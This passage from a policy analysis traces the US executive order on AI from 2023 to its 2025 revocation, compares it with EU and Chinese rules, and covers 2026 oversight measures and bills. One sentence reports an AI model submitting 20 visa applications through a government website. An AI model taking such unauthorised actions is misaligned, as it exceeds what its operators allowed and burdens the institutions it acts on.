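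The order mattered in Brussels because rules for the most advanced models were one of the last disputes holding up the EU's AI Act. Some member states feared that strict rules would hurt young European companies such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and doubted that Washington would ever restrain its own industry. The order gave negotiators evidence that Europe would not be acting alone. Pouget thought they could also borrow from its definitions and reporting requirements.

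The EU deal five weeks later fits this account fairly well. Raul and Mushka observed that the EU added its computing threshold in revisions made after the order, and that threshold measures the same thing as the American one. This doesn't prove that the negotiators copied it, and they chose a different number and attached heavier duties. Still, if the order helped settle the dispute, some of its significance comes from its influence on a law that has outlasted it.

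### Critics who thought the order went too far

Some critics said the order lacked force, while others feared it would lead to too much regulation. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it a "knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape" that could help China, The Washington Times reported on the day of the signing. NetChoice preferred better enforcement of existing laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the administration might turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI" and said, "We don't want to become Europe on tech policy."

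These complaints make sense only if the order had some force, or could acquire it. By February 2024, according to Raul and Mushka, some people in Congress and industry thought it "too powerful" and were campaigning to overturn it or remove the parts that affected companies. Their opposition is evidence that the order was more than a memo to civil servants, but weaker evidence that it was strong on the day Biden signed it. Trade groups often object to modest rules to prevent stricter ones, and Thierer was describing what agencies might do with the order later.

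### How researchers classified the order

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* offers a more systematic comparison. The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, then compared the order with the EU AI Act, China's generative AI rules and bills in Canada and Brazil. They used eleven measures:

- whether the rules have been adopted, whether they are new law, and how developed the jurisdiction's other digital laws are;
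- whom the rules reach, how officials enforce them, and what sanctions they carry;
- how the rules work in practice, for instance through standards and audits;
- how far they align with international frameworks, and whom the government consulted;
- whether they act before or after harm occurs, and whether they target a technology or its uses.

The researchers included only binding rules. They included the order, though they called it "not a traditional regulatory document", because it required developers to report on models above the computing threshold. They left out Britain because its approach had no legally binding requirements and it had no AI bill. They also classed the Bletchley Declaration and Britain's safety institute as soft law, meaning unenforceable commitments. By this test the order belongs with the European and Chinese laws, which supports the White House against anyone who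 dismissed it as a statement of intent.

Within that group, though, the order has the weakest sanctions. The EU and China could both fine companies and stop them from offering a system, while the order created no fines or criminal charges and left agencies with their existing powers. The researchers found that it placed only one direct requirement on industry, the duty to report. NIST would write standards, but the order did not require companies to meet them. The researchers rated both the EU and China "high" for requirements that apply before release. For requirements that apply afterwards, they rated China "high" and the EU "medium". They did not combine the eleven measures into a total, so the comparison gives no overall ranking.

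They overstated one of the order's requirements when they wrote that it "mandates safety tests" before deployment. The interim rule covered only the results of tests that a company had already chosen to run. The reporting duty also may not have applied to any existing model at first. Raul and Mushka noted that some commentators thought no available model met the threshold. According to RANE, White House officials had said they would set the threshold high enough to spare small and medium-sized companies. Scientific American expected the duty to apply to the next version of OpenAI's GPT.

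## What happened to the order and its rivals, 2024 to 2026

Executive Order 14110 gave the US Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to make AI developers report on their largest models. The next day, the White House announced that agencies had reported completing every task due in the order's first 90 days. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) states that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" reports and that developers "now must share" vital information about their most powerful systems. These statements describe a duty to report, and the White House did not yet claim that any company had done so.

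### How much of the order agencies carried out

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI checked the White House's count in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). They divided the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence, beyond the White House's own word, that agencies had met each one. They could confirm that agencies had fully carried out 11 of the 21 requirements due in the first 90 days. Another eight were in progress, and they found no conclusive evidence for the last two.

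Agencies had not necessarily failed at the other ten. The researchers used "in progress" partly for tasks that never end, such as keeping enough visa appointments open for AI experts. The unconfirmed items included new work at the Department of Transportation, for which they found no specific evidence outside the White House's announcement. By the 180-day mark they could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements the White House called complete, or 71 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, had been able to verify fewer than half of the actions in earlier AI orders, so this order did better than its predecessors by his own group's standard.

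The group last updated its count in June 2024, and the only later figures are the administration's. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported in July that agencies had finished all 270-day tasks on schedule. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put the total at more than 100 by the order's first anniversary in October.

That total counts working groups and legal duties equally, though some items were much more substantial than others. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Energy used its new tools to test whether models could help with nuclear weapons. Officials finished a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and from 2025 recipients of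 federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that followed it. The government hired over 250 AI specialists and gave more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other resources.

The White House also took credit for work that began before the order. Its October list includes a Department of Health and Human Services rule on algorithms in medical software, which the department proposed in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order. For critical infrastructure, where the order came closest to calling for future regulation, the list includes safety guidelines for operators and an advisory board that had met three times, but no rule making any of the guidelines mandatory.

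In the same document, the White House called the order's security measures the "boldest actions ever taken to protect Americans" from a broad range of AI risks. This claim resembles the more modest of the two superlatives in the original fact sheet because it makes no explicit comparison with other governments.

### What companies had to report, and what they volunteered

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained the reporting duty at a public event two days before the deadline. She said her department was using the Defense Production Act to run a survey that required companies to tell it whenever they trained a new large language model and to share "the safety data". Stanford HAI recorded her remarks in its line-by-line tracker but marked the duty "in progress", noting that Commerce had not said which companies had to comply.

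By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they owned. The public knows little else about these reports. The administration did not say how many companies had reported, which models they had described, or what the tests had found.

Some of this secrecy was justified because the reports covered unreleased products and the measures protecting them from theft. The Stanford researchers accepted that national security could justify withholding details. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from judging how useful the reporting duty was. An official may have read something alarming and persuaded a company to delay a model, or officials may never have read the reports.

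Commerce proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty in September 2024, with reports due every quarter. It had proposed a rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024. Neither rule was final when Biden left office.

The most direct government testing of 2024 came from voluntary agreements. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The White House listed the resulting tests among the accomplishments of the order's first year, right after the reporting requirement. But section 4.2, which contained that requirement, did not oblige either company to let officials test its models. In July 2024, Apple also joined the voluntary commitments that 15 other companies had made in 2023. The White House announced this in the same statement as the order's completed 270-day tasks.

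The order still deserves some credit for the testing agreements. The Commerce Department set up the institute to help carry out the order's instructions, and a company that already had to hand over its test results had less to lose by cooperating. But Britain's institute had obtained similar promises without a reporting law, so the order was evidently not necessary for such agreements.

### The revocation

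President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, as part of a general order that withdrew dozens of Biden's directives. He criticized "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later he told officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI.

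The parts that had bound private companies fared worst:

| Product of the order | Whom it bound | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and clusters | Developers and cluster owners | Ended with the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | The same companies, had it become final | Still a proposal when Trump took office |
| Memo M-24-10 on the government's own use of AI | Federal agencies | Replaced in April 2025 by a Trump memo that kept chief AI officers and some safeguards for high-impact uses |
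| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | Recipients of federal research money | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Nobody | Outlasted the order as voluntary guidance |
| US AI Safety Institute, set up to support the order | Nobody | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |

Commerce never finished its reporting rule, so the duty to report depended entirely on the order. If the rule had been finished, the new administration would have needed new rule-making to repeal it. The duty had applied for just under a year, since companies did not have to report before January 2024.

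The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than six months before the order was revoked, and none of its main duties applied to companies during that time. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, 13 days after the revocation. Its duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, so AI developers never had to obey both those duties and the order's reporting rules at the same time.

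### Europe delays part of its law

By December 2026 the EU AI Act's bans applied, as did its duties on general-purpose models, including the stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Developers of general-purpose models had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers had until August 2027 to comply.

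The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations began. During that year, the Commission mostly worked through a voluntary code of practice, which companies could sign to show how they meant to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The EU then postponed the largest part of the law. The rules for most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force six days before that deadline, delayed them to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI inside products that already need safety checks to August 2028.

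The EU has delayed some of its AI rules, which weakens an argument critics of Biden's order made in 2023, that the order was fragile while European law was solid. But the delay required months of negotiation between Parliament and Council, and the duties on the largest models stayed in place. China also kept adding to its rules, with measures that have required providers to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

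### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Vice President Harris had argued for nearly the opposite in London in 2023, when she wanted "safety" to cover the full range of harms. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name four months later, when it became CAISI.

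The institute still tests advanced models with their developers' consent. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models. This would have gone further than Sunak's policy, but the government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

Diplomacy also moved away from safety. Biden's officials had continued the work begun at Bletchley by sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI in 2024, with China among more than 100 co-sponsors, and by organising a network of national safety institutes. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observes that these meetings have turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

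### Trump's own order on frontier models

For more than a year, the Trump administration's main goal for AI safety law was to stop states from passing it. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, this changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to take them seriously.

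Trump nearly signed an order in May that would have given the government 90 days to review new models. He withdrew it over fears that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the plan seemed dead for several days.

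On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a shorter version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under its process, the director of the National Security Agency first uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

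Trump's order lets officials examine models more closely than Biden's did, but for fewer dangers and only if the developer agrees. Officials can examine the model itself, whereas under Biden's order the Commerce Department received the company's description of it. They also choose models by capability, which is less crude than using a compute threshold, but a developer can no longer tell from a published number whether its model is covered. The tests concern cyberattacks, while the reports under Biden's order also covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Biden's order also let the government learn of a model while its developer was still planning to train it.

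Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the order in terms that recall the White House's words of 2023 but claim much less. Its statement by Rocco, *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, called the order "one of the federal government's strongest actions to date" on cybersecurity and the national security risks of frontier models. Unlike Biden's claim, this compares the order only with other American measures, on a narrower subject, and places it among the strongest, not above them all. The group's president, Brad Carson, immediately asked Congress to make the protections mandatory.

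Ferren and Nguyen had separate doubts about how it would work. Ferren expected the leading American companies to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later, but pointed out that other models might soon match the hacking abilities of these companies' models. Finding software flaws is often easier than getting school districts and water treatment plants to fix them, and the government had cut its cybersecurity staff. Nguyen thought the hardest task was defining a covered model, because a system that looks harmless in isolated testing may become dangerous once someone connects it to other tools.

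Trump's order begins by praising his administration for removing the "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. Trump thereby attributes more force to Biden's policies than many of Biden's other critics did in 2023. The phrase may refer to the 2023 order, whose only direct constraint on developers was the duty to report.

### Voluntary promises and stronger bills

It became unclear how voluntary the new system was. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed this among the open questions, along with the review process and the definition of a frontier model. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, were writing that a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's existing approach. If they are right, officials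 in 2026 had more influence over releases than Biden's order gave them, despite the ban on licensing in the text. But they made the remark only in passing, and a company's refusal would test it better than a company's agreement.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump then created a task force on AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported in October.

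The task force's first important demand came after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The task force declared that all AI companies had a national security obligation to report and fix such incidents. It did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, and Biden's officials had been similarly vague about penalties.

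In December the companies agreed to deadlines for the September accord. They are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety monitoring teams by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls a month later. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

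Congress had still not passed the law that Biden said was necessary. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and that no agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong".

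Trahan's FRONTIER Act is one of three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power that Biden's order did not give it. Trahan's is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

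The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest. Government evaluators placed inside AI companies would test models even before the companies used them internally. Models would have to meet official safety standards, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved. One of the sponsors, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, had praised Biden's order in 2023 while urging Congress to legislate. The draft has one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.
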